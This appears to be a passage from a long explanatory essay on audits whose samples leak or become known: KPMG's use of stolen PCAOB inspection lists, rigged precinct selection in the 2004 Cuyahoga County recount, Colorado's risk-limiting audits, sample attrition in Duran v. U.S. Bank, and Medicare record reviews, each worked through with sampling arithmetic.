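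The PCAOB had not yet published these results when KPMG reported the leak. The PCAOB then inspected KPMG's audits of ten more banks to replace the ones KPMG had known about, and found deficiencies in the audit of the loan-loss allowance at six of them.

This is a real example of comparing a leaked sample with a fresh one. The SEC does not give a count for the leaked banks, but if none of the seven had a deficiency of this kind, the comparison is 0 of 7 against 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the leak had no effect. There are 17 banks in all, and 6 of them are deficient. If the deficiencies fell at random, there would be 12,376 equally likely ways to place them among the 17 banks. In 210 of these, all six fall among the ten replacements:

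C(10,6) / C(17,6) = 210 / 12,376 ≈ 0.017

This one-sided probability counts only splits that favour the leaked banks. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to about 0.035. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with so few banks the size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 83.

The zero may also be an undercount. The SEC reported no comments on the *general* allowance at the leaked banks, but for the replacements it counted deficiencies in auditing any part of the allowance, including money set aside for particular bad loans. If one of the seven audits of leaked banks had a deficiency in that part, the comparison would be 1 of 7 against 6 of 10, and the one-sided probability would rise to about 0.08.

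The PCAOB also may not have drawn the two groups in the same way. It chooses most audits because it thinks they carry more risk, and it warns that its selections are not a representative sample. Its recent figures for KPMG suggest how much this can matter. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 31 of the 139 audits they had picked for risk (22 percent) and in 5 of the 47 they had picked at random or for a special topic (11 percent). The comparison understates the effect of the leak if the original list contained the riskiest banks, because the replacements should then have done better, and overstates it if the inspectors deliberately chose weak audits as replacements.

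The banks may have differed in other ways too. All seven re-reviewed banks belonged to the monitoring programme, which began before the 2016 leak and may have improved their audits honestly. The SEC does not mention whether the ten replacements also belonged to it. By the time inspectors looked at the replacements, they knew that KPMG had worked on the other banks' allowance files, so they may have examined this area more closely.

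Later inspections suggest that a clean result for seven banks would be unusual but far from impossible. From 2023 through 2025, the PCAOB reviewed KPMG's work on allowances for credit losses, as this kind of item is now called, in 22 audits and found serious deficiencies in 7. At that rate, seven audits in a row would pass about 7 percent of the time without a leak.

The case against KPMG rests mainly on what its staff did, which the SEC documented and the firm admitted. The numbers alone would be weak evidence, but the SEC concluded that the staff's review of the files substantially improved the 2016 results. The replacement inspections give a rough idea of what the regulator might have found without the leak.

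Across the whole firm, the PCAOB's revised 2016 report found deficiencies in 22 of 51 audits, or 43 percent, according to the trade publication CFO. If those counts include the ten replacement banks and their six failures, ten passes in their place would have brought the rate down to 31 percent. The rate was 38 percent in the 2015 inspections, according to Going Concern's *LOL, PwC*, and 26 of 52, or 50 percent, in 2017. These annual figures can't measure the effect of the leaks, because the mix of audits changes from year to year and KPMG was also changing its procedures.

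### Locking the files sooner

New inspections corrected the 2016 results, but they did not prevent audit teams from changing their files if they learned in advance which audits would be inspected. KPMG changed its own rules, which now require its teams to assemble and lock their electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

In a new standard on auditors' general responsibilities, the PCAOB (2024) later cut the maximum time for assembling an audit file from 45 days to 14 for every firm. Bramwell reported in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that one aim was to leave less opportunity for improper changes. Auditors now also do most of this work electronically, which makes it quicker to assemble a file. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents accounting firms, summarized responses to the consultation in its *Comment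 Letter Analysis* (2023). Some investors asked for a limit of two days, while academics objected that even 14 would be costly for firms that did not already work that fast.

The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit (AS 1000)* applies the 14-day limit to firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, starting with financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2024. All other firms follow a year later. The large firms' first full calendar year under the rule was therefore 2025, and they signed most audits for that year in early 2026.

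A shorter limit would have closed many of KPMG's audit files before Wada telephoned on 28 March 2016. The 45-day limit left open the file of any audit that KPMG had signed since 12 February, while a 14-day limit would have left open only those signed since 14 March. Many large companies whose financial year ends in December publish their accounts by about the end of February, so their files would already have been closed. Under KPMG's new two-day rule, hardly any file would have been open.

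Under AS 1215, auditors may not delete anything from an audit file after the deadline for closing it, but they may add material if they record the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. An inspector can then see that a document was added late and give it less weight. These rules would not have helped in 2017, when the audits on the list were unfinished and their files were still open, because at that stage only secrecy protects the sample.

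### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls. The settlement also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), so only part of the penalty was for the leak. Auditors who had passed these exams sent their answers to colleagues. Others found that the link to an exam contained the pass mark, and edited the number to lower it. Some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. An exam also samples what someone knows, and the firm could no longer use these scores to judge whether its staff had learned the material.

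The PCAOB also sanctioned KPMG by publishing criticisms of the firm's quality controls. It normally keeps such criticisms confidential unless a firm fails to address them within a year. It decided that KPMG had failed to address certain criticisms in the PCAOB's 2015 and 2016 reports, according to *PCAOB Makes KPMG Criticisms Public* by NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants.

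Prosecutors also charged the six people named above. Sweet, Whittle, Britt and Holder pleaded guilty, while Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 the jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both remained free while they appealed.

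None of the six convictions survived. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the main question on appeal was whether a confidential inspection list counts as property. The trial judge had thought so, since the PCAOB had spent time and resources making it. But in 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in a different case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not its property. In a July 2023 motion, prosecutors conceded that they could not sufficiently distinguish the inspection lists from those plans. They said that the list had value to the PCAOB only as a regulator, and that the defendants had not set out to take the effort spent compiling it. They asked the court to send the case back so that they could drop it.

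King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the court agreed on 5 December 2023. The government dismissed the charges against Middendorf and Wada. The trial judge cancelled Holder's convictions in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) adds that Sweet, Whittle and Britt had their convictions cancelled too. Holder had also admitted conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that the property ruling did not affect. The judge cancelled that conviction as well because he did not want her to be worse off than the defendants the jury had acquitted of the same charge.

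The appeal did not affect the facts that KPMG had admitted, and the firm's penalty was a separate matter. The SEC could also still sanction individuals, as it did in *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021). But after *Blaszczak*, prosecutors will have difficulty using the wire fraud law to punish the leak of an inspection list.

Some of the harm fell on KPMG's clients, who had done nothing wrong. The law normally keeps the names of inspected companies secret, but the trial revealed many of them. McKenna and colleagues found that these companies were more likely to leave KPMG in the two years after the scandal, while its clients in general were not. They also found that the quality of loan-loss provisions later declined at the named banks that had been in the monitoring programme. They suggest that KPMG may have become less strict with clients it was anxious to keep. Another possibility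 is that KPMG audited these banks with unusual care only while it expected inspections, which would make the earlier results a poor guide to its ordinary work.

### How auditors keep their own clients guessing

A firm such as KPMG faces the same problem as the PCAOB when it audits a company, because the company's staff may work out what it will check. Under AS 2301, the PCAOB's current standard on responding to risks, auditors should therefore include an element of unpredictability in their procedures from year to year. For example, they may test an account they would normally skip as small or low-risk, pick items below the usual size, change the timing, visit different locations, or arrive unannounced. These are only examples, so an auditor can comply without making a surprise visit.

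The PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, gives more specific examples, such as counting cash without warning or watching a stock count on an unexpected date or at an unexpected place. A company that knows which warehouse the auditor will visit can move goods there from another, so that the same goods are counted twice. An unannounced visit makes this harder. The auditor can also ask for counts at all the warehouses on the same day, which prevents double counting even though the company knows the date.

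An auditor who selects items the same way each year can reveal the sample as effectively as a stolen list. AS 1215 describes two ordinary methods, taking all cheques above $10,000 and taking every fortieth invoice starting with number 452. After a few years of the first method, an employee who wants to hide a payment knows to keep it below $10,000. With the second, anyone who has handed over invoices 452, 492 and 532 can predict that 572 is next. Even a random sample becomes known once the auditor asks staff to fetch the documents, so the time between request and delivery also matters.

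Evidence that these rules work is thin, and the strongest is indirect. KPMG was willing to pay a consultant to predict its inspections, which suggests that not knowing the list constrained it. The PCAOB also picks some audits at random to make its inspections less predictable, including 12 of the 64 it inspected at KPMG in 2025. Of the 36 seriously deficient KPMG audits it found from 2023 to 2025, 5 came from outside its risk-based selections, so checking less expected audits does find some failures. Those figures cannot show whether the possibility of a random check made KPMG's auditors more careful with the rest of their work. To learn whether surprise counts have that effect, researchers would need to compare announced and unannounced visits at randomly chosen sites, much as the blood-lead study compared labelled and disguised specimens.

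## The Ohio recount of 2004 and the order of steps in an election audit

Election workers in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, chose the recount sample themselves, so they didn't need a leak, unlike KPMG, which relied on insiders to learn which of its audits the regulator would inspect. According to the prosecutor, the workers secretly counted ballots before a public recount of the 2004 presidential election and then picked precincts they already knew would pass. They changed which precincts would be checked instead of correcting any errors. Newer election audits prevent this largely by taking their steps in a strict order.

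### Ohio's 3 percent rule

George W. Bush beat John Kerry in Ohio by about 118,000 votes out of 5.5 million, which gave him the electoral votes he needed to remain president. The Green and Libertarian candidates asked for a recount. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, had about 600,000 ballots, and the prosecutor later estimated that a full hand count would have taken weeks or months.

The Associated Press's *Prosecutor claims recount rigged in Cuyahoga County* describes how Ohio law let counties avoid a full hand recount. Each county had to count a random 3 percent of its ballots both by hand and by machine. If the two counts agreed, the county could recount the rest by machine. If they differed, it had to draw another random 3 percent. If the counts differed again, it had to count every ballot by hand.

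As the Associated Press describes it, the rule made no allowance for small differences, so one miscounted vote in each sample could force the county to count 600,000 ballots by hand. This gave county staff a strong reason to want samples with no discrepancies, even if they didn't care who won. The law also let each county decide how to make the random selection, as an official from the Ohio Secretary of State's office later testified.

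### What the workers did before 16 December

More than 100 journalists, advocates and residents came to watch the recount on 16 December 2004, according to Cleveland Scene's *Guilt by Association*. The sample was 37 whole precincts. Their hand and machine counts matched, so the county recounted the rest by machine.

Some witnesses were suspicious because they saw long runs of Kerry ballots followed by long runs of Bush ballots. According to *Voters Win! Voters Win!* (Trickey, 2007), George Taylor, a law professor representing the Kerry campaign, complained at the election board's next meeting. Jacqueline Maiden, the board's elections coordinator, admitted that workers had sorted the ballots in advance and said they had done so before recounts for years. The board certified the recount anyway.

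Kevin Baxter, a special prosecutor from another county, alleged that in the days before the recount the workers had not only sorted the ballots but also opened and counted them behind closed doors. He said that if a precinct's hand count did not match the official result, they set that precinct aside and used one that did match. He charged Maiden, the ballot manager Kathleen Dreamer and a colleague, Rosie Grier. He argued that they wanted to avoid work, and did not accuse them of favouring a candidate.

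The defence answered that the staff had followed the office's usual procedure and hidden nothing. Cleveland Scene, which sympathised with the women, reported that the board's lawyer had advised the office to stay consistent with past recounts. Maiden and Dreamer had picked a mix of richer and poorer areas from precincts with at least 550 voters, and believed this counted as random. They had sorted the ballots so that the witnesses could get through the count quickly.

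Even by that account, the sample was not random, because smaller precincts had no chance of selection. Sorting also does not explain the most damaging testimony, in which three election workers told the court that staff had taken some precincts out and put others in. When Baxter asked why, the ballot counter James Santora replied, "Because they didn't match our official count."

### Convictions that did not last

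In January 2007 the jury convicted Maiden and Dreamer of negligent misconduct, a felony, and of failing to perform their duties, a misdemeanour. It acquitted both women of five other charges, including wilful misconduct, and acquitted Grier of all charges, as the Associated Press's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004* and Trickey report. One juror told Cleveland Scene that he did not think the women knew they were doing wrong.

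In March, Judge Peter Corrigan called the public recount "a charade" and sentenced each woman to 18 months in prison, though both stayed free pending their appeals. That spring, Ohio's secretary of state forced all four members of the county election board to resign.

Neither woman served the sentence. *Elections board workers take plea deal* (Turner, 2007) reports that Ohio's chief justice decided Corrigan appeared biased towards the prosecution and had another judge hear the request for a new trial. That judge granted it. On 5 November 2007, the day the new trial was due to start, Maiden and Dreamer pleaded no contest and accepted six months' probation. Under the deal, the judge made no finding of guilt, and the women could have their records cleared if they broke no laws during probation. Baxter said the pleas confirmed his facts, while Dreamer's lawyer insisted that the women had done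 nothing wrong. The evidence that workers swapped precincts is therefore sworn testimony from colleagues, unsupported by a conviction.

Neither the prosecutor nor the defence claimed that the workers had changed the outcome of the election. The county's recount gave Kerry 17 more votes and Bush 6 fewer. Errors in Cuyahoga County alone could have accounted for Bush's statewide lead only if they had moved about 59,000 votes from Kerry to Bush, or roughly one ballot in ten. But the small change in the recount is less reassuring than it looks, because a machine recount can repeat a fault in the machines, and the hand count that might have exposed such a fault covered only precincts that workers had reportedly checked beforehand.

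### The chance of missing every faulty precinct

Suppose a county has N precincts, and in k of them the hand count would differ from the machine count. (In the formula for a leak, k was a share of the sample. Here it is a number of precincts.) If the county draws n precincts at random, the probability that the sample misses every faulty one is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top counts the samples that contain only sound precincts, and the bottom counts all possible samples.

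In a county with 1,000 precincts, 50 of them faulty, the probability that a random sample of 30 would miss every faulty precinct is C(950, 30) / C(1000, 30), or about 21 percent. The sample would therefore include at least one about 79 percent of the time. Ohio required a full hand count only if two samples in a row showed a difference, so the probability of a full hand count would be lower, about 62 percent.

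| Faulty precincts out of 1,000 | Random sample of 30 finds none | Two random samples both find one, so the county counts everything by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 7% |
| 50 | 21% | 62% |
| 100 | 4% | 92% |

Even an honest 3 percent sample was thus a weak check for faults confined to a few precincts, though a good one for widespread faults. If workers pick the sample from precincts that they already know to match, it stops being a check at all. Every possible sample then comes from the N − k sound precincts, so the probability of finding no fault is

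C(N − k, n) / C(N − k, n) = 1

This is true for any number of faulty precincts, as long as at least 30 sound ones remain. In the example, 970 of the 1,000 precincts could be faulty and the sample would still contain none of them.

It also takes little work. If 50 of 1,000 precincts are faulty, workers who count precincts until they have 30 that match would count fewer than 32 on average. They would swap out only one or two, and the selection would look ordinary to witnesses, with precincts from all over the county.

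In Cuyahoga County, the workers could see the result of each check before deciding whether to include it in the sample. They could not alter the machine count to fit the sample, because the official results were already public when they chose it. A public draw before anyone opened a ballot container would have prevented them from choosing the sample by its results. The Ohio Revised Code's *Recount procedure* now requires the board to open the sealed containers in front of any observers who attend, and Cleveland Scene reports that the law required much the same in 2004. The workers broke that rule, but the observers could not prove it that day.

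### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit is designed to let outsiders check how the ballots are selected. Officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported results and continue until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017 and has run one after every statewide election since.

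The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) defines the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit will fail to detect and correct a wrong outcome. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Risk-limiting audits* defines a wrong outcome as one that a full recount would contradict. Colorado set the limit at 3 percent for its November 2025 election, and Boulder County used the same figure in its audit of the June 2026 primary. If the machine count had produced the wrong winner in an audited contest, the audit would have had at least a 97 percent chance of leading to a full hand count. The share of certified winners who are wrong may be far below 3 percent, because machine counts may almost never produce the wrong winner.

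The state must publish the risk limit at least 32 days before the election, so officials cannot loosen it after seeing a close result.

Each county lists its ballots in a manifest, which records every batch, the number of cards in it (a long ballot may have several), the scanner that read it and the container that holds it. The county must keep this list independently of the voting system. Otherwise, a machine that lost a batch might also leave it off the list, and the audit sample could never include those ballots.

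On the tenth day after the election, a Colorado county finishes counting and exports the machine's record of the votes on each ballot card. It checks that the number of records matches the number of cards on the manifest, and that the records add up to the reported totals. It then computes a hash of each file, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file, and uploads everything to the state by 2 p.m. After that, nobody can change a record to match a sampled ballot without detection. The Colorado Secretary of State posts the manifests and hashes online.

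Three days later, at a public meeting, officials randomly pick members of the public to roll a ten-sided die 20 times, which produces a 20-digit random seed. Staff roll the die if no one from the public attends. Until the die is rolled, no one, including the secretary of state, can know or choose which ballots the audit will cover.

Software draws the sample of ballot cards from the seed and the manifests by a published method, so anyone with the same seed and manifests can reproduce the list. If an official dropped an awkward ballot from the list, as workers allegedly dropped awkward precincts in Cuyahoga County, outsiders could detect the change.

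In the comparison step, a board nominated by the main political parties checks the seals on the containers, retrieves the selected cards or watches staff retrieve them, and enters the votes on the paper into software, which compares them with the machine's records. If the discrepancies are too large for the audit to meet the risk limit, the state draws more cards and continues until the evidence is strong enough or a full hand count settles the result. County officials therefore can't stop at a bad sample. They also have less reason to fear a stray mark than Ohio's workers had, because one discrepancy usually leads to checking somewhat more ballots, not all of them.

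Colorado followed this order in its 2026 primary, according to the timetable in the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026). Voters went to the polls on 30 June, counties counted ballots until 10 July, and the state rolled the dice on 13 July. All counties finished their audits by 15 July.

### How 289 cards can check 100,423

In one of those counties, the board examined 289 of 100,423 cards on 14 July and found no discrepancies, according to Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026).

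Such a small sample can be enough because a wrong winner requires many wrong records. In the Republican primary for a seat in Congress, the machines gave Kelley Anne Dennison a lead of 2,721 votes over Christina Blunt among Boulder County's ballots. If Dennison did not lead there, the machines overstated her lead by at least that many votes. One card can add at most two votes to that error, which happens if the machine records a vote for Dennison that the voter gave to Blunt. At least 1,361 cards would therefore have wrong records.

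The formula used for Ohio's precincts also works for these cards. With N = 100,423, k = 1,361 and n = 289, the probability that a random sample misses every wrong record is about 1.9 percent, which is below the risk limit of 3 percent. Colorado's method is more elaborate because it must also handle samples that contain discrepancies, but the reasoning is similar. The wider the margin, the smaller the sample needed. By this calculation, a lead of 12 percent of all ballots would need only about 57 cards, however large the state.

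Suppose that somebody with access to the machine's records learned the list of 289 cards before the county had committed to its results. Of the 1,361 wrong records, about four would belong to cards on the list. If that person corrected those four, the probability that the audit found no errors would rise from 1.9 to 100 percent, but more than 1,350 records would still be wrong, and so would the reported leader. The stated risk limit would still be 3 percent, but it would no longer be valid.

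The manifest must be final before the draw for a similar reason. The software picks positions on a list, so anyone who knew the seed and could still rearrange the list could move wrongly recorded cards to positions the draw would skip.

This order is especially useful when the official in charge has a stake in the result. In July 2026, the office of Secretary of State Jena Griswold selected the contests, held the dice meeting and maintained the software. Griswold was also a candidate in one of the audited contests, the Democratic primary for attorney general. The Boulder audit found no discrepancies in that contest either. Voters who distrusted her office could watch the dice and recompute the list of ballots themselves.

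Other states also roll dice in public for their audits. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes ten employees rolling dice to select whole batches of ballots, which counties then counted by hand. Texas began its first such audit the same month and livestreamed the dice rolls, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026).

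*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies the same pattern to private data, but replaces the dice with a beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. It also cites an older internet procedure for choosing committee members at random, in which the organisers publish the pool of candidates before the random numbers exist. Freezing an AI model before testing it follows the same principle.

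### What the method still assumes

The Colorado Department of State reports that its audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system not working as intended. This does not rule out human mistakes or other problems in an election.

The audit compares machine records with paper, so it can't show whether the right ballots reached the scanner. Boulder County rejected 1,620 mail ballots in the 2026 primary, and the audit's sample excluded them. If staff had rejected some of them wrongly, the audit would not have revealed it. Separately comparing the number of accepted ballots with the number of cards on the manifest helps to catch missing or extra ballots. The county had accepted 98,943 mail ballots and 1,480 cast in person, which add up to the 100,423 cards on the manifest.

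The risk limit also applies only to the contests that the state selects. In *Colorado's election audits are built on math, not politics*, Gonzalez (2026), a county election official, defends this choice against critics who want the closest races audited. She argues that a close race needs more ballots than a lopsided one, but that both audits reach the same level of certainty. This is correct for the selected contests, but not for a close race that nobody selected. She also points out that the board records every contest on each sampled card, which could expose a widespread error but would do little for a race decided by 20 votes. Ten wrong records could reverse that result, and Boulder's sample of 289 cards would miss all ten about 97 percent of the time.

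Colorado also selects contests early. Its rule requires the secretary of state to name them by the Friday after the election, a week before counties commit to their results. During that week, anyone who wanted to alter the count would know which contests the audit's guarantee didn't cover, though they wouldn't know which cards the board would examine. The secretary may also consider whether clerks can finish on time, which is reasonable but could favour contests that are easy to audit.

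Above all, the paper ballots must stay as the voters left them. In Boulder, the state set the seed at 10 a.m. on 13 July and the county began pulling ballots at noon the next day, according to the schedule Boulder County (2026) announced. For part of that time, people with access to the containers could have known which cards the board would examine. They could no longer change the machine's records without detection, but they could have replaced about four paper ballots to match four wrong records. Colorado relies on seals and custody logs to prevent this, and the board must check that the seals match the logs before it examines a card. Rolling dice in public does not protect the audit if somebody can open the containers in private, as the workers did in Cleveland.

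## Courts and samples whose members are known: Duran v. U.S. Bank and health-care claims

Colorado keeps its audit sample unknown until the counties have committed to their results. Courts often can't do the same, because witnesses have to know that they will testify. Agencies that audit medical bills have a similar problem, because doctors learn which bills were sampled when they are asked for the records. In both settings, someone learns the sample while the evidence, or the sample itself, can still change. In Duran v. U.S. Bank, an overtime case, the plaintiffs had this knowledge.

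### Twenty names from a hat

California employers owe most employees overtime pay, but not outside salespeople, who spend more than half their working time selling away from the employer's premises. U.S. Bank classified all its business banking officers, who sold loans and other services to small businesses, as outside salespeople. In December 2001 one of them sued, and the case became a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The bank had to prove that the exemption applied, but it had kept no record of how long the officers worked or where.

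The California Supreme Court's *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2014) describes how the trial judge tried to avoid hearing from the whole class, which eventually had 260 members. In autumn 2006 the judge had a clerk draw the names of 20 officers and five alternates. The 20 would testify, along with the named plaintiffs Samuel Duran and Matt Fitzsimmons, and the judge would apply the findings to everyone. In audit terms, the class was the population and the witnesses were the sample. The judge wanted to use the sample to find the share of officers whom the bank had misclassified and the average overtime they had worked.

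Around the same time, the lawyers for the class dropped some claims to get a trial without a jury. Because this changed the case, the judge gave every member a second chance to leave the class. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2012), the bank asked the judge not to, because officers in the sample might leave to avoid taking part in the trial.

Nine officers left. Four were among the 20 whose names the clerk had drawn, and five were among the other 250, so the rates were 20 percent and 2 percent. If being drawn made no difference, the probability that at least four of the nine leavers would come from the sample is

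Σ C(20, j) × C(250, 9 − j) / C(270, 9), for j from 4 to 9, ≈ 0.0022

or about 1 in 450. The bank's expert also considered chance a very unlikely explanation.

Two of the four, Sean MacClelland and Michael Lewis, declared that the lawyers for the class had urged them to leave. Lewis said the lawyers had called him several times, and MacClelland said they had left intimidating messages on his answering machine. Both men thought the bank had classified them correctly and the lawsuit was frivolous. They also said they had not known they were in the sample. The plaintiffs answered with a letter of 2 November 2006 informing both men that they were in the sample.

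Who was right about the letter matters little to the fairness of the sample. The lawyers knew the names, and the California Supreme Court pointed out that nothing prevented them from assessing each sampled officer's case and encouraging those with weak claims to leave. The court cited the two declarations as evidence of such encouragement but did not decide whether they were accurate.

The unequal rates suggest that being drawn affected the decision to leave, but they don't show why. Some officers may have wanted to avoid testifying, as the bank had predicted. If those officers worked as much overtime as everyone else, their departure would not bias the average. But MacClelland and Lewis apparently had weaker claims than the officers who stayed, and departures like theirs do bias it.

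### How four departures bias an average

Suppose the bank owes nothing to a fifth of 270 officers, who are exempt, and owes each of the others for 12 hours of overtime a week. A representative sample of 20 contains 4 exempt officers and 16 others. Now suppose the 4 exempt officers in the sample leave, along with 5 of the 50 exempt officers outside it.

| Group | Average overtime owed per week | Share exempt |
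|---|---|---|
| Original sample of 20 | 9.6 hours | 20% |
| The 16 who stay in the sample | 12 hours | 0% |
| The 16 plus four random alternates | 11.5 hours | 4% |
| Whole class after all nine departures | 9.9 hours | 17% |

The class hardly changes, because 45 exempt officers are still in it, but the sample has lost almost all of its exempt officers. Even with four random alternates, the sample overstates the class average by about 16 percent. If the lawyers can persuade exempt alternates to leave as well, the overstatement rises to about 21 percent.

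The effect on liability is larger. If a fifth of the class is exempt, a fair sample of 20 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing no exempt officers. Once the four exempt officers leave and random alternates replace them, that chance rises to 0.8 to the power 4, or about 41 percent. In the actual trial, the judge found that the bank had misclassified every witness in the sample and concluded that it had misclassified the entire class.

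Each place in the sample could also change the award substantially. The judge's average of 11.86 hours a week led to an award of about $15 million, including interest. Replacing one officer who is owed nothing with one who is owed for 12 hours a week raises the average of a 20-person sample by 0.6 hours. At the judge's rate, that adds roughly $750,000 to the award.

Richard Drogin, the plaintiffs' statistician, argued that the alternates could replace the four officers who had left the class, and that the result would still be a random sample of those who remained. That would be true if officers outside the sample had left at the same rate and for the same reasons. But if a fifth of all officers would have left once their names were drawn, the other 250 included about 50 such people, and only five of them had left. The remaining 45 or so would share in any award, although the sample now had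 few witnesses like them.

Nobody knows how far the departures moved the real average. A 2008 survey of class members, conducted for the plaintiffs, produced a figure of 14.39 hours, higher than the trial sample's, but the people who answered it also stood to gain from a high number. The two named plaintiffs, Duran and Fitzsimmons, whom the lawyers had chosen, lowered the average. Their lawyers had earlier replaced four named plaintiffs who testified that they spent more than half of their time outside the office, so they may have chosen Duran and Fitzsimmons because of where they worked rather than how many hours they worked.

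Two more of the people drawn for the sample never testified. The judge removed Brian Smith because his duties differed from those of the other officers. Borsay Bryant ignored a subpoena but could still collect a share of the award. The Supreme Court warned that if people can collect without testifying, those with weak cases have a reason to drop out of the sample and benefit from the stronger cases of those who testify.

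### Flaws that secrecy would not have fixed

The Supreme Court had three other objections, which would have applied even if nobody had learned the names in advance. One was the size of the sample, which the judge had set at 20 without consulting the experts or finding out how much the officers differed from one another. In an earlier overtime case, *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, experts for both sides started with 50 pilot depositions, calculated that they would need 286 for a margin of error of one hour a week, and eventually took 295.

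In Duran the margin of error was 5.14 hours, or 43.3 percent of the estimate, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 17 hours. By the usual formula, reducing the margin to one hour would have required sampling roughly 180 of the 260 officers, though the court noted that a larger sample would not have cured the selection bias. The plaintiffs conceded on appeal that the margin was too wide to support the award. The finding that the bank had misclassified every officer was also uncertain, because if 13 percent were exempt, 21 randomly chosen witnesses would still include no exempt officers about 5 percent of the time.

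The third objection was that the bank could not defend itself. It wanted to call officers from outside the sample and submit more than 70 written declarations, many from officers who said they worked mainly outside the office. The plaintiffs disputed these and alleged that the bank's lawyers had coerced some signers. The judge excluded the evidence because it did not fit the trial plan. The Supreme Court held that a defendant facing a statistical case must have a chance to attack the model or show that some class members have no claim. The exclusion also made the bias from the departures harder to see, because the judge never heard from the people who had left.

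### The case after the reversal

The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in 2012 and decertified the class, so the officers could no longer sue as a group. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld this decision and sent the case back for a new trial, but allowed the plaintiffs to apply again to sue as a class.

The plaintiffs applied for class certification before a new judge, and their expert Jon Krosnick surveyed the officers again in 2015 to work out how many witnesses a second trial would need. The answers implied about 23 hours of overtime a week, compared with about 14 in his 2008 survey. Of the 18 officers who answered both surveys, 16 changed their estimates. The plaintiffs blamed fading memories, since the claims went back to 1997. The judge accepted that the passage of time might explain some of the problems, but also saw evidence that self-interest had biased the answers, and refused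 to certify a class in May 2016. The California Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Duran v. U.S. Bank Nat'l. Ass'n* (2018) that January and denied a rehearing the following month.

The Supreme Court had said the first judge should have put the four people who had left back in the sample or, "even better", drawn a new sample from the whole class. The second judge refused to certify a class, so nobody drew a new sample, and more than 16 years of litigation produced no reliable estimate of the overtime.

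### Medicare audits and the request for records

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays most claims without seeing the patient's records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, hires contractors to check some claims afterwards. In a typical audit, the contractor samples paid claims from a doctor, hospital or other provider, asks for the records and decides which payments they support. It may then extrapolate the overpayments to all the provider's claims from the period. States do the same in Medicaid, their programme for people with low incomes. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Use of Statistical Sampling and Extrapolation*, for example, the state's investigators use a sample when checking every item would be impractical.

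Some of these reviews can begin without warning. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2011) did not require notice from contractors that used random claims to measure Medicare's overall error rate or from those that investigated fraud. But a provider learns which claims are in the sample when the contractor requests its records. By then it has given the treatment and received the money, so only the written evidence can still change, as with KPMG's audit files in 2016.

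Extrapolation makes each sampled record worth far more than the claim it supports. Suppose a clinic received $200 for each of 5,000 claims, a contractor samples 50, and the records fail to support 10 of them. The estimated overpayment is 20 percent of $1 million, or $200,000. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) generally has contractors demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval, which here is about $127,000. If the clinic forges notes for five of the ten unsupported claims, the demand falls to about $46,000. The five claims were worth $1,000 in total, but forging the notes saves the clinic more than $80,000. Using the lower limit protects providers from an unlucky sample, but it doesn't correct for altered records.

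### Notes written after the treatment

CMS expects providers to document a service when they provide it, but accepts that some entries will be late or need correction. Under its older rule, from 2012, a late entry had to carry a clear label, its date and its author's name, and the original text had to remain readable, according to CGS Medicare, a CMS contractor. Reviewers had to ignore unsigned or undated notes, such as a remark scribbled in a margin.

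CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) relaxed this rule. Late entries should still show their date and author, but a contractor should not reject a claim merely because this information is missing. Reviewers now look at the whole record and ask for proof of authorship if they doubt that an entry is genuine. In CMS's example, a page from a hospital record contains a physical therapist's note dated 4 October, an undated note of a doctor's visit and a nurse's note dated 4 October. The reviewer should conclude that the doctor also visited on 4 October. This is sensible if nobody has altered the page, but it would also help someone who inserted the doctor's note after the request arrived.

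The provider can also make up for a missing signature. CMS encourages contractors to invite providers to check their records before submitting them, and a doctor can sign a statement that an unsigned entry is hers. Nobody else can sign it for her, and it doesn't count if there is no entry. The statement can't backdate a signature, so if a rule requires a doctor to sign a treatment plan before therapy starts, she can't use it to supply a missing signature later, though she can use it to confirm that an illegible one is hers.

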